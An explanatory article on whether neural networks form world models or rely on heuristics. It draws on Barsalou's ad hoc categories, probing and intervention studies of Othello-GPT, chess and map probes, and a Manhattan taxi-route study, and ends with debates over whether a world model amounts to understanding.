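# Do neural networks have world models, and can they re-sort the same things when the task changes?

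## What is the dispute about?

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. It consists of layers of simple units joined by numerical weights, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs are mostly right. Nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows, so researchers study its behaviour and internal activity to work out what it has learned. Some hold that networks build world models. A world model is an internal state that represents the state of whatever the data describe, such as the position on a game board, and that the network uses to produce its outputs. Others hold that networks learn heuristics, which are narrow rules that give right answers on familiar inputs without tracking any underlying state.

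The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives an example of a heuristic in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. Researchers trained a network to distinguish malignant skin lesions from benign ones, and it did well on photographs similar to its training data. But they noticed that it was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant when the photograph included a ruler. In their data, rulers appeared more often beside malignant lesions.

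A rule like that works for one task on one kind of data. The disagreement is greatest over cases where the task changes but the inputs stay the same. If a network has a model of its subject, it should be able to sort the same inputs differently for a different purpose, as people routinely do.

### How people re-sort the same objects

A house contains a dog, a photo album, a gold watch that nobody wears, an exercise bike, a box of paperbacks and a boiler. If the house is on fire, the dog, the album and the watch belong together as things to save. If the owner is planning a garage sale, the watch belongs with the bike and the paperbacks as things to sell. The objects stay the same, but the grouping changes with the goal. Neither grouping follows ordinary categories, since the album and the paperbacks are both books but end up in different groups each time.

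In *Ad hoc categories*, the psychologist Barsalou (1983) gave this name to categories that people make up to serve a goal, such as things to save from a burning house. These categories cut across the way features cluster in the world. Things with feathers tend to fly and build nests, which is why "bird" is an obvious category, whereas a dog and a watch share almost nothing except that someone might save both from a fire.

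People judge some members of an improvised, or ad hoc, category to be better examples than others. For each of eight such categories, including "ways to make friends", Barsalou asked twelve undergraduates to rank six items by how well they fitted. The rankings agreed at .87, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). A further experiment compared ad hoc categories with common ones like fruit and furniture. Agreement about which members were typical was .56 for the ad hoc categories and .50 for the common ones, and the difference was not significant.

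Ad hoc categories were, however, less firmly established in memory than common ones. When twenty people each named the first four members that came to mind, they produced about 20 different answers per common category and 37 per ad hoc category. People also had trouble recognising an ad hoc category from its members. One set consisted of moving to the remote reaches of Wyoming, sailing around the world, going to Mexico and becoming a drunk in Detroit. These are ways to escape being killed by the Mafia, which is hard to guess without the accompanying story about a man who has double-crossed it. Across the eight ad hoc sets, agreement on the label was .59 without a story and .90 with one. At those levels, a batch of twelve labels would contain nearly six different ideas without a story and slightly more than two with one. The stories did not help with common categories.

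Barsalou's explanation is that people compare each item with a concept of the category and that closer matches are better examples. The concept of fruit is something like an average fruit, but the concept of an ad hoc category gives zero weight to any property that doesn't matter to the goal. Calories carry the most weight in "things not to eat on a diet". According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, later studies confirmed that closeness to an ideal, such as zero calories, predicts typicality in these categories even when hardly any member reaches it. Barsalou's *Ideals, central tendency, and frequency of instantiation as determinants of graded structure* (1985) adds that what determines an item's typicality in a category can change with context.

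These were small experiments on students, and Barsalou drew conclusions only about some ad hoc categories. In his explanation, a person's knowledge of the watch doesn't change, and the goal determines which parts of it are relevant. One side of the dispute thinks neural networks can work this way too.

### Some terms

An input's representation is the pattern of activity it produces in each layer of a network. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for an item such as a word or an image, and researchers use the distance between two embeddings to measure how different the items are. A language model is a network that learns by predicting the next word or piece of a word in a text. It first turns each piece into an embedding, then revises that embedding layer by layer using the surrounding text.

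To find out what a representation contains, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a given fact from the representation. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) illustrates this with grammar. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a model should continue with "are", although the nearest noun is singular. A probe might recover from the model's activity that the subject is plural. That would show the information is present, but it could still have no effect on the next word.

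In an intervention, researchers change a representation directly and check whether the model's output changes as predicted. In one study, erasing the information about singular and plural made a model worse at matching verbs to their subjects. Millière and Buckner point out that a model's mistakes allow another check. If the model wrongly writes "is" and the probe also detects "singular", changing the representation to "plural" should correct the verb.

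In in-context learning, a network adapts to a task using material in the prompt, without changing its weights. For example, a user might list five household objects marked "take" or "leave" and ask how to mark a sixth. Those five examples are part of the task context, which is the goal, instruction or surrounding examples that determine the right way to sort.

### Two hypotheses and three predictions

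Write *x* for an input, such as a description of an object, *g* for a goal and *y* for the network's answer. On the shared-state hypothesis the network first computes a state that does not depend on the goal, and a separate readout for each goal then takes its categories from that state:

*s* = *M*(*x*), and *y* = *c*<sub>*g*</sub>(*s*).

On the separate-functions hypothesis there is no common state, and training produces one function per task:

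*y* = *h*<sub>*g*</sub>(*x*).

As they stand, the formulas do not exclude each other, because if *M* simply copied its input, any *h*<sub>*g*</sub> would count as a readout. The shared-state hypothesis therefore needs two further conditions. First, inputs that describe the same state of affairs must lead to the same *s*, as when two orders of play end in the same board position. Second, the readouts must be simple compared with *M*, so that the network does the difficult computation once and reuses the result. Millière and Buckner's minimal definition of a world model is similar. It requires that relations among the internal states mirror relations among the things they represent, and that the network's success depend on this mirroring.

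Under those conditions, the hypotheses differ in how quickly a network should learn a new goal. Suppose *s* records eight yes-or-no facts about each object, such as whether it is alive or whether a stranger would pay for it, and the new goal depends on exactly one of them. The rule could be any of these facts or its opposite, which makes sixteen possibilities. A well-chosen labelled example eliminates half of the remaining rules, so four examples can be enough. A learner with no such state, and no bias towards any particular function of its raw inputs, would need a label for every input, which is more than a million labels even if inputs are only twenty binary digits long.

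Real networks have an inductive bias, meaning that they tend to learn a certain kind of function from a few examples of a new task. A function learned for an old task may happen to suit the new one, so quick transfer is good evidence for a shared state only when the new goal is unlike the old ones.

The hypotheses also differ in how consistent the network's errors should be. Under a shared state, a mistake in *s* should affect every task where the mistaken fact matters. If the network represents the watch as worthless, it should leave the watch in the fire and also leave it out of the sale. Suppose the network gets one object in ten wrong under each of two goals. If every error starts in *M* and spoils both answers, both will be wrong for one object in ten. If two separate functions err independently, both will be wrong for only one in a hundred. In practice, separate functions trained on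 similar data will share some errors, so the rate may well fall in between. Agreement on easy items is weak evidence of a shared state, because any two accurate functions will agree on them.

Interventions provide the most direct test. If the tasks share a state *s* and we replace it with an altered state *s*′ in which the dog is a toy, the answer for every goal *g* should change to *c*<sub>*g*</sub>(*s*′), so the dog should no longer be among the things to save and should now be among the things to sell. If the tasks use separate functions, there is no reason to expect a change that flips the answer about the fire to affect the answer about the sale. The test has to look for these particular new answers, because crude damage to a network would also disturb all its tasks at once and would be no evidence for a shared state.

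### Why the two abilities can come apart

A network could have a world model and still be unable to re-sort objects when the task changes. For example, a network trained only to decide what to save from a fire might use the value, weight and owner of every object to make that decision, but be unable to use the same information to choose what to sell when given the words "garage sale". A probe would still find all the information the sale requires. Researchers call a representation deployable if it affects behaviour in a new task, and inert if a probe can decode it there but the network does not use it. In this example, the information would be inert in the garage sale even though the network uses it in the fire.

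It is just as possible for a language model to sort the six objects correctly under both goals without any state that represents the house or its contents. It might have learned from hundreds of lists of things to sell at garage sales and hundreds of pages of fire-safety advice, and simply recall which words go with which. Barsalou noted that even for people, the garage-sale category stops being ad hoc after a few garage sales. Few of the textbook examples can be new to a model trained on much of the internet, so a convincing test has to use goals for which no ready-made list exists.

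The dispute involves three separate questions: whether a network encodes a state of the world, whether it uses that state, and whether it can use it for a goal it was not trained on. A yes to one does not guarantee a yes to the next.

### World models that emerge and world models that companies build

The idea of a world model is older than the field of AI. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting. According to Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*, programmers in the 1960s wrote such models by hand for toy blocks on a table but could not scale them up to realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them altogether.

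Deep learning revived the idea in two forms. An emergent world model is an internal state that tracks the world, which a network develops as a by-product of training to predict the next word or move. A purpose-built world model is a system built to predict how an environment will change. Mitchell notes that reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by reward, has a formal definition of a world model as a network that uses the current state and an action to compute a representation from which one can predict the next state.

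Purpose-built world models are now an industry. Ars Technica's *Simulating everything, sort of* (2026) treats them as a product category alongside language models. Fei-Fei Li, founder of World Labs, says they learn the structure of space and time, such as how a garden looks from an angle no camera has captured. Fortune (2026), which quotes her, also reports the complaint that the term is one of the "most overloaded" in AI. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports that LeCun, who left Meta in 2025 to found AMI Labs, is developing a system that predicts the results of actions and can plan a sequence of them towards a goal.

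Calling a product a world model does not establish that it contains one. A video simulator might draw a convincing garden from one consistent internal layout, or from many local rules about leaves and shadows. The same two hypotheses apply to a chatbot, which may contain a world model even if nobody markets it as one.

### Who holds which view

LeCun's doubts are about the physical world. According to Jo, he said in Seoul in October 2026 that language models capture the knowledge in text, images and video but lack a reliable understanding of physical cause and effect. He granted that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams. His evidence was that robots still struggle with chores a ten-year-old can do without training. This claim is narrow enough that it could be true even if a language model tracked a chess position perfectly.

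Gary Marcus, professor emeritus at New York University, told Marketplace (2025) that world models are key to artificial general intelligence. The programme contrasted them with language models, which it said predict words without a true internal understanding of how the world works.

Mitchell's doubt is a matter of degree. She uses a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT that ranks models by the questions they can answer. The lowest level is a stored table of answers, followed by a map of the solar system, an orrery (a mechanical model whose planets move), and a simulator that can work out what would happen if the Sun were heavier. Mitchell is willing to call the geometry of word embeddings map-like, and to compare a language model's tracking of who does what in a story to an orrery. When she wrote the post, before LeCun left Meta, she knew of little evidence for anything like a causal simulator.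 Her position does not seem to have softened much since. In an August 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, she discussed why AI does not "think" or "reason" as humans do.

On the other side, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, makes the boldest claim. In a passage Mitchell quotes, he argues that text is a projection of the world, so a network that learns to predict text accurately must learn a compressed, usable representation of that world. Millière and Buckner argue that a sceptic can't dismiss a claim like this by saying the network only predicts words, because that confuses what a system was trained to do with a full description of what it does.

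Kenneth Li, Martin Wattenberg and Neel Nanda have made a more limited case, based on experiments. In 2023 Li, Wattenberg and colleagues reported that a network trained only on move lists from the board game Othello had formed a representation of the board, and that altering this representation changed the moves the network predicted. Nanda, Wattenberg and a colleague reported the same later that year. Millière and Buckner accept the representation as a world model in their minimal sense. They think it is unclear whether the network meets the stronger requirement that a model support planning, and they consider it more controversial to claim that language models trained on ordinary text have anything comparable for the real world.

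## What would show that a network has a world model, and does any network pass?

People on both sides of the dispute use "world model" to mean different things, so many of their arguments don't address the same question. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose a definition that experiments can test. All three had worked on the Othello network, and their definition unsurprisingly suits experiments of that kind.

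Whether a network has a world model depends on what happens inside it rather than on how well it performs. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the moves so far in a table, but some researchers think it would be unhelpful to say this program has a model of the game.

### The robot vacuum cleaner

Their example is a network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner. The world, *w*, is a real living room with everything in it. A camera turns the room into a picture, *x* = *α*(*w*), and the network turns the picture into motor commands, *y*. We can cut the network at a layer in the middle. The layers before the cut compute a pattern of activity, *z* = *f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*), and the layers after it compute the commands from that pattern, *y* = *f*<sub>2</sub>(*z*).

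A floor plan with the robot's position marked on it is much simpler than the room. Call this simplified state *s* = *φ*(*w*). The network contains a world model if a simple function *p*, such as a probe, recovers the state from the activity at the cut:

*p*(*f*<sub>1</sub>(*α*(*w*))) = *φ*(*w*).

There are two routes from the room to a position on the floor plan, and both must give the same position. One goes through the camera, the network and the probe. In the other, someone looks at the room and marks the plan. Both *p* and *φ* have to be simple, because otherwise one could apply any function to the network's activity and call the result a model of something.

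The equation still admits some trivial cases, which the definition excludes with further conditions. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function could get the state straight from the input. If a beacon on the ceiling sent the robot its coordinates, the network could contain them without having to work them out. A world model is "emergent" only if no equally simple function could get the state from the output. If the robot's task were to report its position, the network would have to compute that position anyway.

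Finally, a world model is "causal" if its state determines some aspect of the output, which for the vacuum cleaner is its motion. Suppose researchers change the robot's position, as represented inside the network, from the middle of the carpet to right beside a wall, while the camera still shows open carpet. If the network uses that position to steer, the robot should turn. A world model is causally complete if its state determines the entire output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think a system like ChatGPT is unlikely ever to have a causally complete world model. For general-purpose systems they expect at most a "local" world model, which operates only for some subjects or situations.

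These requirements are deliberately minimal. The network doesn't have to use the state for more than one task. It also doesn't have to predict the effects of actions, so the definition matches the map, rather than the orrery or the simulator, on the scale that Mitchell borrowed from Andreas.

### Why a successful probe is not enough

A probe can succeed even when the network has no world model. For example, a powerful enough probe on a game-playing network could extract the list of past moves and calculate the board itself, which is one reason researchers keep probes small. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which only multiplies each number in a representation by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

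The input might also give the answer away. Even a network with random weights passes on some information about what went into it, so researchers train the same probe on an untrained copy of the network and look at the difference. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a stricter comparison. The floor is the best score that a predictor can reach from a simple description of the input, one that leaves out the computation in question. The ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. What matters is how much of the gap the probe recovers:

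(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

With a floor of 0.6 and a ceiling of 1, a probe that scores 0.8 recovers half the gap.

Neither control shows that the network uses what the probe finds, so researchers also have to intervene on the network. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg cite a 2017 experiment by Alec Radford and colleagues on a network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews. One unit tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote favourable text when the researchers held that unit at one and unfavourable text when they held it at zero. The unit is a causal model of the reviewer's mood, but an incomplete one, because mood alone does not determine the next letter.

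### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of moves shows which squares are occupied but not who owns them.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer GPT-type network on such lists. Its vocabulary was 60 symbols, one for each square where a player can place a disc, and nothing in the data described the squares as a grid. The network learned to predict the next move from 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it had not memorised games, the researchers trained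 another copy without the games that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes did badly. The best misclassified 20.4% of squares, compared with 26.7% for the best on an untrained network. A slightly larger, non-linear probe misclassified only 1.7%, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network never got below 25%. The probe could not have been calculating the board by itself, because it failed on the untrained network, which received the same moves.

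In each intervention, Li and colleagues picked a disc on the board and adjusted the network's activity in small steps until the probe's output changed to the opposite colour. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, since those layers would otherwise have used unedited information from earlier moves. Then they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves missed as errors. The average fell from 2.68 errors per position without the edit to 0.12 with it. On a thousand altered boards that no legal game could produce, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have been relying on memorised continuations of those boards, because they had never occurred in training.

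The linear probes had failed because of how the squares were labelled. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) therefore labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from that player's point of view. A linear probe then classified about 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% for black and white labels and 61.8% for always guessing the most common state of the square at that stage of the game. Colour was hard for a linear probe to detect because the pattern that meant "black" on one move meant "white" on the next.

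Editing also became simpler. Adding the "mine" pattern to the network's activity was enough to flip a disc, with 0.10 errors per position compared with 2.72 without the change. Erasing a disc also worked, with 0.02 errors.

The choice of labels strongly affects how a linear probe compares with Garg's baseline. The baseline uses who placed each disc but ignores every flip, and it gets about 80% of squares right. The linear probe for colour scores lower, so it gives no evidence that the network computes flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" closes 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

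Othello-GPT has a world model by the 2025 criteria. A simple probe recovers the board from the network's activations, and no comparably simple function seems to recover it from the list of moves. The legal next moves don't determine the board either, since many different boards allow the same moves. When researchers edit the network's representation of the board, its predictions change to match.

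In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the Othello experiment with seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They conclude that all seven learned the layout of the board as well as the game. The models reached up to 99% accuracy on a test they call unsupervised grounding, and the board features they learned were highly similar. The internal board is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one small network. But a network could learn these features without using them, so the edits to a network's internal board remain the better evidence that it uses that board.

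### A board made of local rules

In 2024, another group of researchers traced what individual units in Othello-GPT do. Their best guess was that the network had learned a set of independent heuristics, but they could not rule out that it had also learned something more compact.

One unit, for example, applies this rule: if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then have to correct the error. The network also does not reuse the rule for the same pattern elsewhere on the board. In the later layers, 610 units recognise, almost without error, groups of patterns that make one particular move legal. Some units respond only to how far the game has progressed, which is useful because corner squares are almost never legal early on.

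Nanda and colleagues had already found signs of shortcuts. From about the thirtieth move, the network sometimes gets the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it gets the whole board right, and this becomes more common as the game goes on. Near the end, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough to identify them.

The 2025 criteria don't restrict how the layers before the cut arrive at the state, so a board computed by hundreds of local rules can qualify as a world model just as one computed by a single general rule can. The network's limited depth is also a reason to expect local rules. As Nanda and colleagues point out, a network of this type could update the board one move at a time only if it had as many layers as the game has moves. A game can last 60 moves and the network has eight layers, so it has to work out the board from all the moves more or less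 at once.

Someone with a more demanding definition can still deny that the network has a world model. Mitchell has described human world models as "compressed, simulatable models of how aspects of the world work", and a separate rule for every part of the board is not very compressed. The criteria don't require compression. Even a giant table listing the board for every possible sequence of moves would meet them, provided that the program then worked out the legal moves from the board. The test with the missing openings rules out a table of whole games, but not a large stock of local rules, since the same small patterns of discs turn up whatever the opening.

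The word "heuristic" covers two kinds of rule here. The rule about A4 updates part of a board that the network goes on to use, so it is a component of the world model. A rule that predicts legal moves from the stage of the game bypasses the board, so it counts against the world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept that Othello-GPT contains both kinds, and treat it as having a world model that only partly explains its behaviour. But the board still matters late in the game. When Nanda and colleagues edited the board in late positions, the network made only 0.112 errors on average.

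Later studies also support the idea that the board is a real intermediate step. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) continues the search for local rules but still describes the network as updating its board and then using it to predict moves. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained a network of the same size and tried editing it at every layer. Single edits worked best after the fourth and fifth of its eight layers and failed after the sixth. The earlier layers were still gathering information from past moves, and the later ones computed the legal moves without retrieving more information from them. We would expect this pattern if the computation runs through a board.

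### When prediction does not require the board

Brodjian and colleagues also changed the rules of the game and trained a new network on each version. In some versions discs never flip, and in some a player may place a disc next to any of their own without trapping anything. They scored edits from −1, where the prediction still matches the original board, to +1, where it matches the edited one. They scored probes from 0, for guessing each square's most common state, to 1, for no mistakes.

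| Version of Othello | Linear probe on the network | Linear probe on the raw moves | Edit score, three methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.975 | 0.792 | +0.81 to +0.83 |
| Easier placement, with flips | 0.947 | 0.888 | −0.06 to +0.66 |
| Easier placement, no flips | 0.988 | 0.988 | −0.96 to −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.97 to −0.93 |

The last row is a clear case of information that a probe can decode but the network does not use. With standard placement and no flips, every game fills the same checkerboard in a different order, so a disc's square determines its colour. Probes decode the board perfectly, even from an untrained network, but every attempt to edit it fails. The network does not need to represent colour separately from position, and its training data contains no example of what happens when a disc has the other colour.

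The third row is harder to interpret, because there the legal moves do depend on the colours. One of the three methods, which Brodjian and colleagues call an inverse map, learns to produce the network's activity from a given board, without using a probe, and then overwrites the activity at one layer. When they fitted this map to a single point in the game, it scored +0.86. So a failed edit may only mean that researchers have not found the right way to make it.

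They found something similar in a network that predicts what a simple camera will see as two discs drift across a flat space. Linear probes recovered the discs' positions and velocities fairly well, but using the probes to move a disc barely changed the predicted picture. The inverse map did change it, but by writing a rough version of the next picture into the network. They found no sign that the network predicted pictures from a list of positions.

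Their explanation relies on the idea of a causal state, the smallest summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does. Training doesn't reward a network for keeping anything more. A summary simpler than the board is hard to find in standard Othello, with its constant flips, but there may be one in the world of drifting discs. This suggests making the network's summary serve more purposes. They trained a version in which the network had to fix its internal state before it received the viewpoint of the next picture. In a test with a coarse, eight-pixel camera, the scores of the two probe-based methods rose from +0.21 to +0.55 and from −0.07 to +0.42. The gain disappeared when the last step had access to the whole history instead.

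That result bears on the choice between a shared state and separate functions. A network with a single narrow task can do it without a world model, but a world model becomes useful when the network must answer many possible questions from the same internal state. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar lesson from a study of Othello, in which a network trained on random games passed coherence tests that one trained on championship games failed.

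### Chess, maps and dates

The next evidence came from chess engines and from language models that are now several generations old, so it is mainly of historical interest. According to Brodjian and colleagues, Adam Karvonen showed in 2024 that edits like those in Othello also work on a network trained on chess games. After the edit, the network plays moves that are legal on the edited board. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest neural chess engine. Leela receives the board as its input, so finding the current position with a probe would not be evidence of a world model. They found that Leela represents the best moves later in the game, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on this representation.

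The best-known evidence from ordinary language models concerned places and dates. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave place names to Llama-2, a model from 2023, and trained linear probes to predict the places' coordinates. For places around the world, the probes accounted for 88% of the variation in the smallest version of the model and 91% in the largest. However, a place's name is often a clue to its location, and Garg found that short runs of letters in the names alone accounted for 61%. The probes still accounted for 70% and 77% of the remaining variation, which is good evidence of a world map. There was no good evidence of a map of New York City, where the probes accounted for 22% and 36% of the variation and spelling alone accounted for 33%.

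The results for dates were also mixed. For the largest model, the probes recovered 86% of the gap for the release dates of songs, films and books, but only 54% for the dates of news headlines.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also think it would take more work to show that the maps are learned in their sense. Statistics on which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear map of the world, so the network's map might come from the data without much computation by the network.

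### Larger models

*Agentic Large Language Models* distinguishes a weak sense of "world model", in which a probe can decode the state of the world, from a strong sense, in which the world model must also be coherent, affect the output and support generalisation to new situations. The paper concludes that the evidence for world models in language models is mostly for the weak sense.

Some of that evidence is still good. Garg re-examined probes that Samuel Marks and Tegmark had trained to tell true statements from false ones. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers were right 97% of the time about translations from Spanish, while a predictor that used only the wording was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. So the probes had found something more general than wording. Other probes identified a chatbot user's age, gender, education and social status with 94% to 98% accuracy, which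 seemed to show that the chatbot represents those traits. But the wording of the conversations was enough to reach 92% to 98%, because the researchers had used conversations written to display the traits. Those scores therefore don't show whether the chatbot has a model of its user.

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, come closer to repeating the Othello experiment in language. They trained probes to recover the positions of objects from a model's activity, checked whether the positions formed a consistent space, and intervened to see whether the model used them. They conclude that language models contain linear models of space. Their data were synthetic arrangements of objects, so they found at most a local world model. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) applies the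 same two tests, decoding and intervention, to worlds that a model learns about from its prompt.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) offers evidence on the other side. It examined models that had to say what was in a box after a series of changes. When a question about one box arrived, the models gathered the relevant parts of the text and worked out the answer then. They did not seem to keep an up-to-date record of every box. The paper suggests this is because training does not encourage a model to learn things that are irrelevant to the task. Brodjian and colleagues give a similar explanation for their drifting discs.

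A probe would still find the contents of the box inside the model just before it answered, because the contents are the answer. A state that can be read directly from the output is not emergent, and finding it inside the model is no more impressive than finding a robot's position inside a robot whose task is to announce it. Experiments on language models therefore need to look for facts about the world that the current question does not ask for.

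Of the networks discussed here, the Othello network has the most complete evidence for a world model so far. There is good evidence that large language models encode facts about the world, and some evidence that they use those facts in restricted settings. No one has shown that their answers in general come from a single coherent state.

### Does a world model amount to understanding?

Othello-GPT interests some people because of what it suggests about understanding. In 2023 Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, called it a compelling demonstration that language models build world models, and said he was comfortable saying that "to some extent, they do understand the world". Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, argue that this doesn't follow, because understanding does not consist in having a world model, which they define as an internal record of objects, their states and how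 those states change. They do not claim that AI is incapable of understanding.

The first example comes from Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer built out of dominoes. To test whether 641 is prime, someone sets up 641 dominoes in a row and tips the first. If the number has a divisor other than 1 and itself, a particular stretch of dominoes falls. Suppose we ask why a domino in that stretch never falls. Someone with a model that tracks every domino could answer that its neighbours never fell, and neither did theirs. The better answer is that 641 is prime, but a record of which dominoes fell doesn't include that idea.

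Gupta and Pruthi's other examples are a proof and a theory. Don Zagier published a one-sentence proof that certain prime numbers are sums of two squares. Many mathematicians can check each step but struggle to understand the proof. A model that tracks the steps could confirm that each one is valid without being able to identify the crucial one or explain why anyone would think of it. Likewise, someone can picture electrons jumping between fixed orbits, as in Niels Bohr's model of the atom, without knowing that Bohr proposed the jumps to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Gupta and Pruthi hold that someone who doesn't know this has not understood the theory.

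They reject the obvious reply that a world model could include more abstract states, such as "641 is prime". They argue that if any state can be added, the idea of a world model can't be refuted, and the claim that world models capture understanding becomes circular because the states already contain the understanding.

Researchers can test whether a network has a particular abstract state. Suppose a network predicts which dominoes will fall in a setup where one stretch falls if a number is prime and another falls if it isn't. If the network has a state for "prime", switching that state to "not prime" should make it predict that the other stretch falls. If the prediction doesn't change, that is evidence against the network having such a state. Othello-GPT provides a modest example of an abstract state. Whether a disc is "mine" or "yours" depends on whose turn it is, but a linear probe can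 read these labels from the network far more accurately than it can read black and white.

The reply works less well for Zagier and Bohr. Bohr needed the jumps because of the state of physics in 1913, which is not part of any state of an atom. A model of the history of physics might include it, but then the reply would depend on the choice of what to model, much as Gupta and Pruthi say.

Others would narrow the claim or drop the word "understanding". Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think researchers should ask whether a network has a world model in their sense, because asking whether it "understands" invites misunderstanding. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) keeps the word and takes the probes and edits as strong evidence that Othello-GPT has the kind of internal model that understanding requires. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts Ng's claim if "understanding" refers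 only to the demonstrated use of a representation in the domain where researchers tested it. It warns against going further, since a system can reason well with a model it has acquired and still be unable to acquire another. On that reading, the experiments show only that Othello-GPT understands which moves are legal in Othello.

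## Does a network's world model carry over to a new task?

Othello-GPT uses its internal board to predict legal moves, but this doesn't show that it could use the board for anything else. Someone who can follow a game of Othello can also say which player has more discs, without practicing. Researchers have looked for a similar ability in networks, first by altering a familiar task and then by training networks on new tasks.

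### Two tests from automata theory

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed two tests that need only a network's outputs. The tests apply to any world that works like a finite automaton, which is always in one of a limited number of states and moves between them by fixed rules. Othello is such a world, and so is a taxi ride, where the state is the current intersection and the destination.

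The usual test at the time was whether a network's predicted next move was legal. A variant of Connect Four shows that a program can do well on this test with no information about the grid. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until the whole grid is full. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

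The new tests compare longer continuations. In the compression test, two sequences of moves lead to the same state. The same continuations are legal after both, so the network should allow the same ones. In the distinction test, two sequences lead to different states, and the network should allow some continuations after one that it rejects after the other. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, guarantees that such continuations exist, though they may be long. The distinction test is scored on precision, the share of the network's distinctions that are real, and recall, the share of real distinctions that the network makes.

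Networks give almost every move at least a tiny probability, so a continuation counts as allowed if each of its steps has a probability above 1%.

### The New York taxi network

Vafa and colleagues turned taxi rides in Manhattan into lists of directions, each starting with an origin and a destination. Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on three versions of the data: the shortest routes, the shortest routes with distances randomly changed to imitate traffic, and random walks through the city.

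All three networks did very well by the usual standards. Nearly every predicted turn was legal, and between 96% and 99% of complete routes were valid. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. Linear probes recovered the current intersection in more than 90% of cases.

The researchers then forced the networks to take detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. The last two columns of the table give the share of routes that were still valid.

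| Training data | Probe for intersection | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall | 10% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

For the network trained on shortest routes, even a 1% chance of a detour at each turn reduced valid routes from 99% to 69%.

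Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that the best network's routes implied. They kept the real intersections and added an imaginary street only when a route required one. The resulting map had streets that pointed in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. To check whether occasional errors had caused this, they drew another map from correct routes with errors added at the same rate, and it looked much more like Manhattan.

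The network trained on random walks saw far more data than the others, but that is probably not the main reason it did better. The training set with traffic had about ten times as many routes as the plain shortest-route set, yet the network trained on it had no higher compression score. Random walks also pass through places that no sensible route would, so they prepare a network for detours.

Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the two networks from the original Othello study. The one trained on random legal games scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for precision and 1.00 for recall, and it finished nearly all its games legally whatever moves the researchers forced on it. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27 on the same measures, and when the researchers forced random moves on it 10% of the time, only 5% of its games stayed legal. The Othello-GPT trained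 on random games therefore has a coherent board for the task it learned.

### Is the map wrong, or does the driver get lost?

The compression test is strict because a pair of sequences fails if just one of 30 sampled continuations contains a turn to which the network assigns a low probability after the other sequence. A score of 0.50 therefore doesn't mean that the network confuses half the intersections in Manhattan.

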